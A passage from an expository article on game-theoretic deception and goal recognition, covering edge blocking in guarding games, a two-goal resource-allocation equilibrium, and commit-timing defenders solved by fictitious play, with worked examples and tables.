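Some of the new program's unknowns must be whole numbers, which makes it a mixed-integer program and much harder to solve. In the worst case, the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the graph and with $K$. Testing every combination does not avoid this difficulty. A 6-by-6 grid has 120 one-way moves between neighbouring cells, which gives 7,140 pairs to test, each with its own linear program.

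Ang and colleagues therefore propose a greedy method that uses the flows from the dual. The total flow along an edge, over all types, is the probability that the attacker uses it. It is also the edge's shadow price, the rate at which the defender's value rises when a tiny penalty appears on that edge. The greedy method goes as follows:

1. Solve the guarding game and find the edge with the largest total flow.
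2. Block that edge.
3. Solve the game again with the block in place, and repeat until $K$ edges are blocked.

A shadow price is accurate only for tiny penalties, because attackers change their routes to avoid larger ones. In the small graph, half of all attackers go from S to A, so a penalty of 10 on that edge would raise the defender's value by 5 if attackers kept to their routes, but the actual rise is only 2.5, to 15. No other single penalty of 10 does better on this graph. Solving the game again after each block accounts for these reactions before the next choice. In the experiments, this consistently gave the defender much more than blocking the $K$ edges with the highest initial flows.

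### Results on small grids

Ang and colleagues illustrate the two methods on a grid with two equally likely targets. The defender earns 10 for each step of correct protection, the attacker loses nothing for its steps, and the defender may put a penalty of 10 on each of three edges.

| Method of choosing the edges | Defender's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| No edges blocked | 30.0 |
| Greedy | 40.0 |
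| Mixed-integer program (optimal) | 43.3 |

Without blocks, the defender can expect the equivalent of three steps of correct protection. The best choice of edges raises this expected payoff by 13.3, and the greedy method achieves three quarters of that gain. A penalty of 10 is no more than the attacker loses in one step of correct protection, so an attacker may sometimes accept it rather than take a longer route. The blocks in this experiment therefore penalize the use of an edge without closing it, and a defender who can't collect that penalty shouldn't expect the same improvement from a barrier that only slows people down.

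Ang and colleagues then averaged results over 1,000 randomly generated 6-by-6 grids, with random starting points, targets and priors, and two blocked edges. On average, the greedy method's payoffs were close to the optimal ones, and both were higher than the payoff without blocks. The mixed-integer program's running time grew exponentially with the number of targets, while the greedy method's grew slowly. Larger grids slowed both methods considerably.

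When Ang and colleagues let the defender block more edges on 6-by-6 grids, the greedy method took longer than the mixed-integer program and achieved similar payoffs. The greedy method has to solve a new linear program after every block, so its computation grows with $K$ even when the exact program is easy to solve. On a small graph with many blocks, it makes sense to try the exact program first.

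The grids are small and synthetic, and every payoff assumes that both sides play the strategies the program computed. The experiments show how close the greedy method comes to the model's optimum, but not how a real intruder would respond to the blocks. Ang and colleagues also don't compare their blocks with ones chosen to reduce worst-case distinctiveness, so they don't show how much a designer loses on a typical grid by ignoring deception.

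Later design research at the Yeoh Lab, led by one of the four authors, has focused on agents who act imperfectly rather than deceptively. A 2025 method trains a machine-learning model to predict worst-case distinctiveness for a given layout and pattern of behaviour, then adjusts the layout to lower it. In experiments with human participants, the adjusted layouts made people's goals easier to recognize. The method can account for people who take poor routes, but it treats their pattern of behaviour as fixed, whereas a strategic attacker would adapt to the new layout.

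## A moving attacker and a defender who allocates resources step by step

Remembering the attacker's whole route soon becomes impractical. But in the two-goal game of *Deceptive Path Planning*, Rostobaya and colleagues show that the defender needs to remember only the shortest distance so far between the attacker and the likelier goal.

### The game

As in the guarding game, the attacker starts at a known place and has a secret goal drawn with known probabilities, but here there are only two possible goals. Each road's length is both the time the attacker needs to cross it and the amount of resources the defender can assign in that time. At each step the attacker chooses a road, and the defender sees the choice and permanently assigns all of that road's resources to one of the two goals.

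The game is zero-sum. The defender's payoff, which is also the attacker's loss, is the total amount of resources that ends up at the true goal. An attacker who enters the wrong goal and then leaves reveals its true goal. The defender then protects that goal, and the attacker's loss grows by the full distance between the two. If the defender knew the true goal from the start, the attacker would take a shortest path to it and lose an amount equal to the path's length.

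In this made-up example map, the attacker starts at S and wants the harbour H with probability 0.6 or the depot D with probability 0.4. X and Y are junctions.

| Road | Length |
|---|---|
| S to X | 2 |
| X to H | 4 |
| X to Y | 2 |
| Y to H | 3 |
| Y to D | 3 |
| S to D | 5 |

The shortest route to the harbour runs through X and has length 6, and the shortest to the depot is the direct road of length 5. A defender who knew the goal would therefore earn $0.6 \times 6 + 0.4 \times 5 = 5.6$ on average.

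### Protecting the harbour in proportion to new progress

Let $c_t$ be the attacker's smallest distance from the likelier goal up to and including step $t$, and let $w_t$ be the length of the road it takes in that step. The defender protects the likelier goal with probability

$$\frac{c_{t-1} - c_t}{w_t}$$

and the other goal otherwise. The numerator is the new progress that the attacker has just made. It can't exceed $w_t$, because a road of length 2 can't bring anyone more than 2 closer to the harbour. It is zero whenever the attacker moves away from the harbour or goes back over old ground.

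On the example map, the rule works out as follows:

| Step | Closest distance to the harbour, before and after | Chance of protecting the harbour | Expected resources for the harbour | Expected resources for the depot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S to X | 6, 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| X to H | 4, 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| X to Y | 4, 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Y to H | 3, 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Y to D | 3, 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| S to D | 6, 6 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

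An attacker bound for the harbour pays $2 + 4 = 6$ if it goes straight there from X, and $2 + 1 + 3 = 6$ if it goes round through Y. This is no accident of the numbers. The expected amount that goes to the harbour in any step is the length of the road times the probability of protecting the harbour:

$$w_t \cdot \frac{c_{t-1} - c_t}{w_t} = c_{t-1} - c_t$$

Over a journey of $T$ steps, these differences add up to

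$$(c_0 - c_1) + (c_1 - c_2) + \dots + (c_{T-1} - c_T) = c_0 - c_T$$

because everything between the first and last terms cancels. An attacker who reaches the harbour without visiting the depot ends with $c_T = 0$, so it pays exactly $c_0$, the shortest distance from the start. If it visits the depot first, $c_T$ is at most the distance from the depot to the harbour, and the attacker then has to pay that whole distance on the way back. Its total again can't fall below $c_0$.

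So an attacker heading for the likelier goal incurs at least as high a cost as it would if the defender had known its goal from the start. The proof does not rely on beliefs or on any assumption about how the attacker chooses its path.

Attackers bound for the depot do better. The direct road has a cost of 5, while the route through X and Y has a cost of $0 + 1 + 3 = 4$, although it is two units longer. They set out towards the harbour first, which on average makes the defender waste its first three units. Walking back and forth doesn't help them any more, because the defender counts each bit of progress only once, and a second trip from S to X sends resources to the depot. Rostobaya and colleagues show that an attacker bound for the less likely goal never gains by visiting a place twice.

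### An attacker who copies the other type

The rule guarantees the defender $0.6 \times 6 + 0.4 \times 4 = 5.2$. To show that no other strategy guarantees more, Rostobaya and colleagues construct a matching strategy for the attacker and prove that the two form a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each side's moves are optimal given the defender's beliefs, which follow from the attacker's strategy. They use the weak form, which places no restriction on the defender's beliefs after moves that the attacker would never make under the strategy.

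In the example, every attacker bound for the depot takes the route S, X, Y, D. Attackers bound for the harbour all go to X. From there one third go straight to the harbour, and two thirds go on to Y before turning off. Out of 100 attackers, 60 want the harbour and 40 want the depot, so the numbers on each road are:

| Step | Bound for the harbour | Bound for the depot | Defender's belief in the harbour |
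|---|---|---|---|
| S to X | 60 | 40 | 0.6 |
| X to H | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| X to Y | 40 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Y to H | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| Y to D | 0 | 40 | 0 |

Against this attacker, no defender can earn more than 5.2. On each road, the defender does best by protecting the goal that most of the travellers want. This earns $0.6 \times 2$ from S to X, $0.2 \times 4$ from X to H, $0.4 \times 2$ from X to Y, and $0.4 \times 3$ on each of the two roads out of Y, for a total of 5.2.

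This calculation treats each step separately, which would be a mistake in many games. It works here because the attacker's routes don't depend on where the defender has put its resources. Protecting the harbour now doesn't change where the attacker goes next or what the defender will learn from that move, so the defender loses nothing by allocating resources according to its current belief.

### Why the defender mixes on the road to Y

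As in the feint game, a 50–50 belief leaves the defender's choice on the road from X to Y open, and the attackers' reactions settle it:

| What the defender protects from X to Y | Lowest cost for harbour attackers | Lowest cost for depot attackers | Defender's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harbour, always | 6 | 3 | 4.8 |
| Each goal half the time | 6 | 4 | 5.2 |
| The depot, always | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

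If the defender always protected the harbour there, attackers bound for the harbour would stop going through Y, and those bound for the depot would gain 3. If it always protected the depot, harbour attackers would all go through Y and save a unit. Protecting each target with equal probability makes harbour attackers indifferent between their two routes, which is necessary for some of them to keep using each one.

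These attackers gain nothing by copying the depot route, since their loss is 6 either way, but they make it hard for the defender to single out the attackers who do gain. If they all went straight from X to the harbour, anyone seen heading for Y would be bound for the depot. The defender would then protect the depot on that road, and the other attackers would lose their advantage.

A defender that could divide a road's resources between the goals could earn the same without randomizing, by giving one unit to each goal between X and Y. On a grid where every step has length 1, new progress is always 0 or 1, so the rule is deterministic.

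### The construction on any map

The same recipe works on any map from which both goals stay reachable. The attacker first finds the cheapest route to the less likely goal against the defender's rule. This is an ordinary shortest-path problem once each place is paired with the closest distance so far, so there is no need to build the game tree, which would be endless because the attacker may wander for as long as it likes. The route has up to three stretches:

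| Stretch of the route | What the rule protects | Belief in the likelier goal |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | The likelier goal, at every step | Stays at the prior |
| Middle | Sometimes one goal and sometimes the other | 1/2 |
| End | The less likely goal, at every step | 0 |

The belief in the likelier goal can only fall along this route, because only attackers bound for that goal ever leave it. If the priors are $b_1$ and $b_2$, with $b_1$ the larger, an attacker bound for the likelier goal stays on the route through the middle stretch with probability $b_2/b_1$ and otherwise leaves when the opening ends. The attackers still on the route are then equally likely to be bound for either goal, so the belief falls to one half. Any stretch may be missing. The routes are the same for every $b_1$ from one half upwards, and only the proportions of attackers taking them change.

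No attacker in this equilibrium takes the direct road from S to D, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine the defender's belief if an attacker takes that road. The defender can still act because its rule depends on distances. The attacker has come no closer to the harbour, so the defender protects the depot. The guarantee also holds after unexpected moves like this one.

### Value of information as a measure of deception

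How much does the attacker gain by keeping its goal secret? Rostobaya and colleagues measure this by the value of information, the share of its payoff that the defender loses by not knowing the goal:

$$\text{value of information} = \frac{U_{\text{known}} - U}{U_{\text{known}}}$$

where $U_{\text{known}}$ is the defender's expected payoff when it knows the goal and $U$ is its payoff when it doesn't. On the example map this is $(5.6 - 5.2)/5.6$, or about 7 percent.

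Unlike measures based on an observer's beliefs, the value of information reflects only deception that changes where resources go. It also varies a good deal with the map. Rostobaya and colleagues show four layouts with the same prior of 0.7 and 0.3. In one of them, the paths to the two goals separate at once, so the attacker gains nothing from deception and goes straight to its goal.

At the other extreme, one goal lies on the way to the other. On the grid from the first section, a shortest route from E3 to G2 (in A5) passes through G3 (in C5). Suppose G2 has a prior of 0.6 and G3 has 0.4. The defender protects G2 for the first four steps, so it gains nothing from an attacker who wants G3. The defender's payoff is $0.6 \times 6 = 3.6$, compared with 5.2 if it knew the goal, so the value of information is 31 percent. Even if G3 had a prior of 0.49, the defender would do best on average by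 leaving it unprotected.

On every map, the guarantee holds attackers bound for the likelier goal to the full shortest distance, and everything that deception saves goes to attackers bound for the less likely one. The payoff also values a unit of resources equally at both goals, as the guarding game did when $q$ was the same for every target.

### Tests against a standard observer

Rostobaya and colleagues compared their defender with one who estimates each goal's probability using the detour formula of Dragan and colleagues, then protects the more probable goal. Both defenders faced the equilibrium attacker on a 10-by-10 grid with obstacles, where the two goals had prior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The more likely goal was 15 steps from the start.

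| Defender | Payoff against attackers bound for the likelier goal | Payoff against attackers bound for the other goal | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium rule | 15 | 6 | 11.4 |
| Detour formula | 8.33 | 15 | 11 |

The overall difference is small, but the detour formula did far better than the equilibrium rule against attackers bound for the less likely goal and far worse against the rest. Its 8.33 is an average over attackers bound for the likelier goal. The third of them who left the shared route early incurred the full 15, and the two thirds who stayed on it longer incurred only 5.

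This comparison overstates how well the detour formula performs, because the attacker wasn't trying to exploit it. An attacker who knew the formula would always take the route that gives the defender a payoff of 5 when heading for the likelier goal. Even if nothing else changed, the defender's expected payoff would fall to $0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 15 = 9$. The formula therefore guarantees at most 9 on this grid, while the equilibrium rule guarantees 11.4.

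The two defenders can earn the same in such a test even though one has a worse guarantee. On the map with the harbour and the depot, the detour formula with $\beta = 1$ gives the harbour a probability of 80 percent after the attacker moves from X to Y, so the defender who uses the formula always protects the harbour on that road. This defender earns 5.2 against the equilibrium attacker, the same as the defender who uses the equilibrium rule, but attackers who know this defender's strategy can hold it to 4.8.

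For a larger test, Rostobaya and colleagues generated 20-by-20 grids with obstacles in 0 to 40 percent of the cells, using 200 grids for each density. They kept the start, the goals and the priors the same. They also used the one-sided method to compute ambiguous and exaggerated paths for the attacker. Against the equilibrium defender, the equilibrium attacker did best, followed by the attacker who took ambiguous paths and then the one who took exaggerated paths.

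More obstacles lowered the average value of information but widened its range. Obstacles that keep the routes to the two goals together for longer help the attacker, while those that force the routes apart early help the defender. On grids without obstacles, the detour formula and the equilibrium rule led to the same actions, so the standard observer did equally well. As on the smaller grid, the standard observer faced only the attacker built for the equilibrium, so its results are little evidence of how it would fare against an attacker who had studied it.

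### The Eater and the Mover

A forerunner of this game uses no prior. In *The Eater and the Mover Game* (Rostobaya, Guan and colleagues, 2023), the attacker, called the Mover, moves on an open grid with a stock of bananas at each of two goals. After every move, the defender, called the Eater, eats one banana from one of the goals or half a banana from each. The Mover wants as many bananas as possible left at its true goal. The Eater maximizes the smaller of the two amounts it would have eaten if one goal or the other were the true one. The game isn't zero-sum because the Eater's payoff covers both possibilities, while the Mover's depends only on its true goal.

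At equilibrium, the Mover takes a shortest path and first makes all its ambiguous moves, which change its distance to both goals equally. After an ambiguous move, the Eater adds the number of bananas already eaten at each goal to the Mover's remaining distance to that goal. It eats from the goal with the lower total, or half from each if the totals are equal. Once the Mover moves toward one goal and away from the other, the Eater eats from the goal the Mover is approaching.

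In the two-goal version of the earlier grid, the Mover starts in E3, five steps from G1 in B1 and four steps from G3 in C5. Its first two moves, up to C3, are ambiguous. The Eater eats one banana from G3 after the first move, which evens out the totals, and half a banana from each goal after the second. The Mover then needs two more steps to reach G3 or three to reach G1, so the Eater ends up with 3.5 bananas in either case.

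On the same grid, with a prior of 0.6 for G1, the rule from the 2025 game earns 5 from attackers bound for G1 but only 2 from those bound for G3, for an average of 3.8. The Eater earns 0.3 less on average but never less than 3.5. The 2025 game is also worth 3.5 to the defender at even odds and more at every other prior, so on this grid planning for the worst case is equivalent to planning for even odds.

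Rostobaya and colleagues prove that the Mover never gains by exaggerating against the Eater. A step towards the wrong goal can save the Mover at most one banana later, and it always adds a step towards the true goal, on which the Mover loses one banana. In their illustration, a Mover that makes its ambiguous moves first loses four bananas, one that makes them last loses five, and one that first heads for the wrong goal loses six. The proof depends on the open grid. On the map with the harbour and the depot, going from S to X brings an attacker no closer to the depot, yet it lowers the cost of getting there from 5 to 4.

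### Where the assumptions matter

The defender's rule depends on the prior only through which goal is likelier, so a defender who puts the harbour's probability at 0.9 when it is actually 0.6 still plays the best strategy. Ranking the goals in the wrong order lowers the expected payoff. If the harbour's true probability is 0.3, the rule from the example earns $0.3 \times 6 + 0.7 \times 4 = 4.6$, while the same rule with the depot in the harbour's place would earn 5. On this map, that second rule earns 5 against either type of attacker, so a defender with little confidence in its prior could use it and give up only 0.2 if the harbour's probability is 0.6.

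Movement in the model is deterministic. If bad weather sometimes pushed the attacker onto the wrong road, the sum of new progress would still cancel along whatever path it took, and an attacker who reached the likelier goal would still incur a loss of at least the shortest distance. But the equilibrium would no longer follow, because the attacker couldn't control how many of each type appear on each road.

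Missed sightings harm the defender more, because it has to assign resources to each road as the attacker crosses it and can't work out how much further an unseen attacker has gone.

The method is also limited to two goals. Pan and colleagues describe a linear program that handles more, but it uses a game tree that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Finally, only the attacker has a secret, and the defender can't affect its movement. *Deception and Counter Deception in Adversarial Graph Traversal Game* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and Shishika, 2026) drops both assumptions. A Blue player crosses a map to a secret goal at the lowest cost, while a Red player raises the cost of roads and hides which changes it can make. Each player watches the other and updates its beliefs.

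The new equilibria differ from the one with the harbour and the depot. In an example where only Blue has a secret, both types of Blue randomize, each sometimes copying the other's best path until the two paths split. In the 2025 game, only the likelier type randomizes. When only Red has a secret, it keeps Blue's belief at the prior of 80 percent until Blue has committed to a route. Rostobaya and colleagues point out that a 50–50 belief, which some researchers treat as the ideal for a deceiver, need not be ideal when a player cares about the outcome and uses beliefs only as a means. On the earlier grid, for example, the attacker passed through G3 unhindered while the defender's belief in G2 stayed at 0.6.

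Rostobaya and colleagues use the value of information to compare the two secrets. In their main example, Blue lowers its expected cost by 22 percent by hiding its goal when Red has no secret, but by only 9 percent when Red has one. Red's secret raises Blue's expected cost by 8 percent when Red knows Blue's goal and by 25 percent when Red doesn't. They prove that if one side's secret is worth less when both sides have one, the other side's secret is always worth more.

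## Deciding when to stop watching and commit

In the guarding game, the defender chooses again at every step, so a wrong guess loses it only one step of protection. Some defenders can choose only once, such as a commander who has time to send a single reserve unit to the harbour or the depot, but not to one and then the other. Bernardini and colleagues (2025) call this problem time-sensitive goal recognition. The defender watches the attacker approach and decides when to commit irreversibly to one target. The longer it waits, the better its evidence about which target to choose, but the less time it has to reinforce that target.

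### One irrevocable choice

As in the guarding game, the attacker has a secret target and the defender watches every step, but the attacker must now choose its route from a list of walks that both sides know. If the defender commits when the attacker has a distance $x$ left to travel, the defence succeeds with probability $q(x)$ if the defender chose the right target and fails otherwise. The game is zero-sum, and the defender's payoff is its chance of success.

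The attacker's strategy is a set of walks, one for each target it might have. A prefix is the part of a walk that the defender has seen so far, and a prefix cut is a set of prefixes that contains exactly one prefix of each walk in the attacker's strategy. The defender's strategy is a prefix cut, which determines when it commits, and a target to protect for each prefix in the cut. The cut contains only one prefix of each walk, so the defender commits exactly once whichever walk the attacker takes.

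Both sides can randomize their strategies, but they do all their planning before the attacker sets out, so an attacker who notices the reserve unit leaving its base can't change course.

### A short route and an ambiguous one

Bernardini and colleagues work through a small example, in which the attacker starts at O and is equally likely to want d1 or d2:

| Route | Roads, with their lengths | Total length |
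|---|---|---|
| Direct to d1 | O to S1 (1), S1 to d1 (2) | 3 |
| Direct to d2 | O to S2 (1), S2 to d2 (2) | 3 |
| Ambiguous to d1 | O to P (2), P to R1 (1), R1 to d1 (1) | 4 |
| Ambiguous to d2 | O to P (2), P to R2 (1), R2 to d2 (1) | 4 |

A direct route reveals the target at S1 or S2, two units before the agent reaches it. The route through P is one unit longer but doesn't reveal the target until R1 or R2, one unit before arrival.

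Only three prefix cuts are worth considering, because any other makes the defender keep waiting after it knows the target. The defender can commit at O, before the attacker moves; at S1, S2 or P, after the first move; or at S1, S2, R1 or R2, once it is certain of the target.

Suppose that $q(x) = x/4$, so that the chance of success falls steadily as the attacker gets closer. The defender's payoffs are then:

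| Where the defender commits | Attackers go direct | Attackers go through P |
|---|---|---|
| At O, choosing the target by coin toss | 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 |
| At S1, S2 or P, with a coin toss at P | 1/2 | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 |
| At S1, S2, R1 or R2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Guessing at P and waiting for certainty at R1 or R2 have the same payoff, so the defender's real choice is between committing at O and waiting. Let it commit at O with probability $r$. Its guarantee is highest where the two types of route are equally good for the attacker:

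$$\tfrac38 r + \tfrac12 (1-r) = \tfrac12 r + \tfrac14 (1-r), \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \tfrac23$$

The defence then succeeds with probability 5/12, or about 42 percent. Attackers prevent a higher success rate by going direct two thirds of the time, which makes committing at O and waiting equally good for the defender.

At the outset, the defender commits to d1 with probability 1/3, to d2 with probability 1/3, and otherwise waits. It succeeds with probability 5/12 whichever target the attacker is heading for, so a mistake about the prior wouldn't lower this guarantee.

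If the defender couldn't watch, it would have to commit at O, all attackers would go direct, and the defender would succeed 37.5 percent of the time. Being able to watch raises this to 41.7 percent.

### When watching is worth nothing

Now let the defender respond a little faster, with $q(x) = \min(x/3, 1)$. It is certain to be ready in time if it commits to the right target while the attacker is at least three units away.

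| Where the defender commits | Attackers go direct | Attackers go through P |
|---|---|---|
| At O, choosing the target by coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Later | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Committing at O guarantees the defender 1/2. The attacker can prevent the defender from earning more by going through P at least half the time, because waiting then also earns at most 1/2. The value of the game is therefore 1/2, and in every equilibrium the defender commits before the attacker has moved.

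It does this even though waiting would reveal the target every time. On the route through P, certainty comes with only one unit left, when a correct decision succeeds a third of the time, whereas a blind guess at the start succeeds half the time. Bernardini and colleagues trace the change to the ceiling on $q$. With $q(x) = x/4$, an attacker who took the longer route gave an early defender more time to prepare. Now three units are enough to reach the ceiling, so the extra unit does not hurt the attacker. As in the feint game with $c = 0$, the observer gains nothing by watching when misleading it carries no penalty.

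The benefit returns if the defender becomes faster still. Write $q(x) = \min(x/L, 1)$, where $L$ is the distance at which a correct decision is sure to succeed. On the same graph:

| $L$ | Guarantee without watching | Value of the game | Gain from watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.417 | 0.042 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

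A defender with $L = 3$ who could afford either cameras along the roads or faster vehicles would gain nothing from the cameras alone. Faster vehicles alone wouldn't help it either, because it would still be guessing. With both, it could protect the right target every time. (At $L = 2$ waiting is as safe as guessing, and it does better if the attacker carelessly goes direct.)

### The best reply to a known attacker

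The small graph is easy to solve by hand, but the number of prefix cuts grows extremely fast. If every walk has six steps, with two choices at each, there are 64 walks, 127 prefixes and more than 200 billion cuts. Bernardini and colleagues avoid listing the cuts by solving an easier problem, which is what the defender should do if it knows how often the attacker uses each walk. They prove that the answer splits into two parts.

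One part is the choice of target. After each prefix $\alpha$, the defender works out what it would earn by committing at once to target $d$:

$$\hat q(\alpha, d) = P(d \mid \alpha) \times \text{average of } q(x) \text{ over the walks to } d \text{ that begin with } \alpha$$

and picks the target for which this is largest. That need not be the most probable target. If the attacker is 60 percent likely to want a target one unit away and 40 percent likely to want one three units away, then with $q(x) = x/4$ the nearer target earns $0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.15$ and the farther one $0.4 \times 0.75 = 0.30$. The defender should protect the farther one, because it has probably left the other too late.

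The rest is an optimal stopping problem, in which someone watches a random process unfold and has to decide, using only what has happened so far, when to stop and collect a payoff. AitSahlia, in *Stochastic Optimal Stopping*, traces such problems to Abraham Wald's work on sequential statistics, where the question was how much data to gather before choosing between two hypotheses. The standard method works backwards from the end. Let $\hat q(\alpha)$ be the payoff from committing to the best target after $\alpha$, and let $\Phi(\alpha)$ be the most the defender can expect from that point on. At the end of a walk, the two are equal. Everywhere else

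$$\Phi(\alpha) = \max\Big\{\hat q(\alpha),\; \sum_{\alpha'} P(\alpha' \mid \alpha)\, \Phi(\alpha')\Big\}$$

where the sum runs over the prefixes that are one step longer. The defender commits as soon as committing is at least as good as waiting.

Take the small graph with $q(x) = x/4$, and suppose that the defender expects three quarters of attackers to go direct. Working backwards, it finds that $\Phi$ is 1/4 at R1 and R2, 1/4 at P, and 1/2 at S1 and S2. At O it compares

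$$\text{commit: } \tfrac12\left(\tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac34 + \tfrac14 \cdot 1\right) = 0.406, \qquad \text{wait: } \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac14 = 0.438$$

and waits. If two thirds of attackers went direct, as in equilibrium, both figures would be 5/12. With the six-step walks, the defender would need one such comparison for each of the 63 prefixes that can still continue, instead of a search through 200 billion cuts.

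All the probabilities in this calculation come from the attacker's strategy, which in turn depends on what the attacker expects the defender to do. This circularity makes strategic actors hard to recognize. A defender who always waits because it expects three quarters of attackers to go direct will earn only 1/4 once they all switch to the route through P.

The attacker's best reply is simpler. Let $\rho(\alpha, d)$ be the probability that the defender commits to $d$ after seeing the prefix $\alpha$. An attacker bound for $d$ looks for the walk that minimizes

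$$\sum_k \rho(\alpha_k, d)\, q(x_k)$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the prefix after $k$ steps and $x_k$ is the distance left. It can do this separately for each target. With five targets and 1,000 walks to each, there are $10^{15}$ attacker strategies, but the attacker has to evaluate only 5,000 walks.

### Fictitious play

Bernardini and colleagues combine the two best replies by fictitious play, a method that George Brown proposed around 1950. Both sides play the game repeatedly in simulation. In each round, each side chooses its best reply, assuming the other will choose at random from its past choices. The output is each side's average play over all the rounds.

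Here is what happens on the small graph with $q(x) = x/4$, if the defender can either commit at O by coin toss or wait until it is certain. It starts by waiting, attackers start by going direct, and each side repeats its last choice when two are equally good:

| After | Defender commits at O | Attackers go direct | Defender's guarantee | Most a defender can earn against these attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
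| 1 round | 0% | 100% | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 10 rounds | 80% | 40% | 0.400 | 0.450 |
| 100 rounds | 62% | 62% | 0.405 | 0.423 |
| Equilibrium | 67% | 67% | 0.417 | 0.417 |

The defender begins by waiting, so attackers move to the route through P. Committing early then becomes attractive to the defender, so attackers return to the direct routes, and the cycle repeats. An ordinary recognizer gets stuck in these cycles of trust and distrust, but here the averages stabilize.

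Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that this works in every zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. The last two columns of the table lie on either side of the value after every round, and both approach it as the number of rounds grows. The theorem does not specify how many rounds that takes. Progress can also reverse. In the example, the defender's guarantee was lower after 31 rounds (0.387) than after ten, so it makes sense to keep the best average strategy found so far as well as the latest one.

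How slow can it be? Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, work out the speed that Robinson's argument implies. If the two sides have $m$ and $n$ strategies, the gap between the two bounds after $t$ rounds is at most a constant times

$$t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$$

On the small graph, with four strategies for the attacker and five sensible ones for the defender, halving the gap could take 128 times as many rounds. On a realistic map, the exponent is too close to zero for the bound to be useful.

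In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the gap in fictitious play always shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$, so that halving it takes four times as many rounds. Daskalakis and Pan found games in which it shrinks more slowly, but only if the players break ties in an especially unhelpful way. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives a ten-strategy game that has no ties after the first round and in which the gap shrinks like $t^{-1/3}$. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) gives a game with $(k+1)^2 - 5$ strategies per side in which the gap shrinks like $t^{-1/k}$, for every integer $k \geq 2$. With 76 strategies per side ($k = 8$), halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds.

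Mathematicians built these games to converge slowly. In preliminary simulations by Daskalakis and Pan, games with random payoffs converged at about the rate Karlin expected, and recognition games on maps may well converge quickly too. A defender doesn't have to rely on this, because it can measure the gap between what its average strategy guarantees and the most any strategy could guarantee. The attacker's best reply to the defender's average strategy gives the guarantee, and the defender's best reply to the attacker's average strategy gives an upper limit. Fictitious play already computes both replies in every round.

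Work on computer networks includes a check of this kind. *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* (2022) treats intrusion prevention as a stopping game for both sides and solves it with a variant of fictitious play. It tracks exploitability, which measures how much the players could gain by switching from the computed strategies to best replies, and finds that it converges. The strategies then did almost as well on an emulated network as in simulation. The model covers only when each side acts, not which action it takes. In *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), the attacker chooses when to begin and end an intrusion, while the defender can act several times based on its beliefs about whether an intrusion is under way. This defender can't directly observe the attack's timing, whereas the defender on the map can see the attacker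 coming and needs to know where it is going.

Bernardini and colleagues chose fictitious play because the defender has too many strategies to list in an ordinary linear program. But a linear program could instead use the probabilities $\rho(\alpha, d)$ as its unknowns, much as the guarding game uses the probability of protecting each target at each node. It would maximize the average of $V_d$ over the targets, with $V_d$ no greater than the attacker's sum above for any walk to $d$, and with the values of $\rho$ along each walk adding up to one. This would give the exact solution without any cuts. The program could still be large, since five targets with 1,000 forty-step walks each might produce a million unknowns, so fictitious play may be a faster way to get a good approximation.

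### Tests on a grid and a city map

The experiments used an open 30-by-30 grid and a 256-by-256 grid map of part of Shanghai, with obstacles. Both are far larger than the 6-by-6 grids mostly used to test the guarding game. For each map and each number of targets from two to five, Bernardini and colleagues ran 200 problems with random origins and targets. They gave the attacker up to 1,000 walks to each target, and ran 10,000 rounds of fictitious play per problem on the open grid and 1,000 on the Shanghai map. They set $L$, the distance at which protection becomes certain, to the length of the longest walk on the list, or to a half, a third or a quarter of it.

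They compared the resulting defender with two simpler ones:

| Defender | When it commits | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Before the attacker moves | The one farthest from the origin |
| Perimeter | When the attacker has first come within half of a target's distance from the origin | That target |

The fictitious-play defender earned more than either of the other two, and its lead was largest with many targets. Its payoff was higher for smaller $L$ and usually decreased as targets were added. But on the Shanghai map, its payoff increased slightly from four targets to five, which Bernardini and colleagues attribute to the layout of the streets and obstacles. On the open grid, computing time grew roughly in proportion to the number of targets.

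Both of the simpler defenders are fairly easy to beat. With five equally likely targets, the immediate defender can't succeed more than a fifth of the time, however fast it responds. The perimeter defender follows a fixed rule that an attacker can plan around. On the small graph, its perimeter would have a radius of 1.5, so an attacker on a direct route would still be outside it at S1 and would next appear at the target, too late for the defender to respond.

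Bernardini and colleagues did not test a defender based on an ordinary recognizer because they considered the two frameworks too different to compare directly. But a recognizer is easy to turn into a defender. For example, it could commit as soon as the detour formula gave some goal a probability of 80 percent. Such a defender would at least use the attacker's route and the relative likelihood of all the targets. Bernardini and colleagues also don't specify whether the attacker adapted to each of the simpler defenders. If it was instead prepared for the defender produced by fictitious play, it may have exploited the simpler ones less than it could have, as the equilibrium attacker did with the standard observer in Rostobaya and colleagues' tests.

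Bernardini and colleagues also do not report the gap between the two bounds at the end of their runs. The Shanghai problems were larger than those on the open grid but got a tenth as many rounds. The defender's true guarantee there could be somewhat below the payoff it earned against the computed attacker. Computing one more best reply per problem would have shown by how much.

### Routes that aren't on the list

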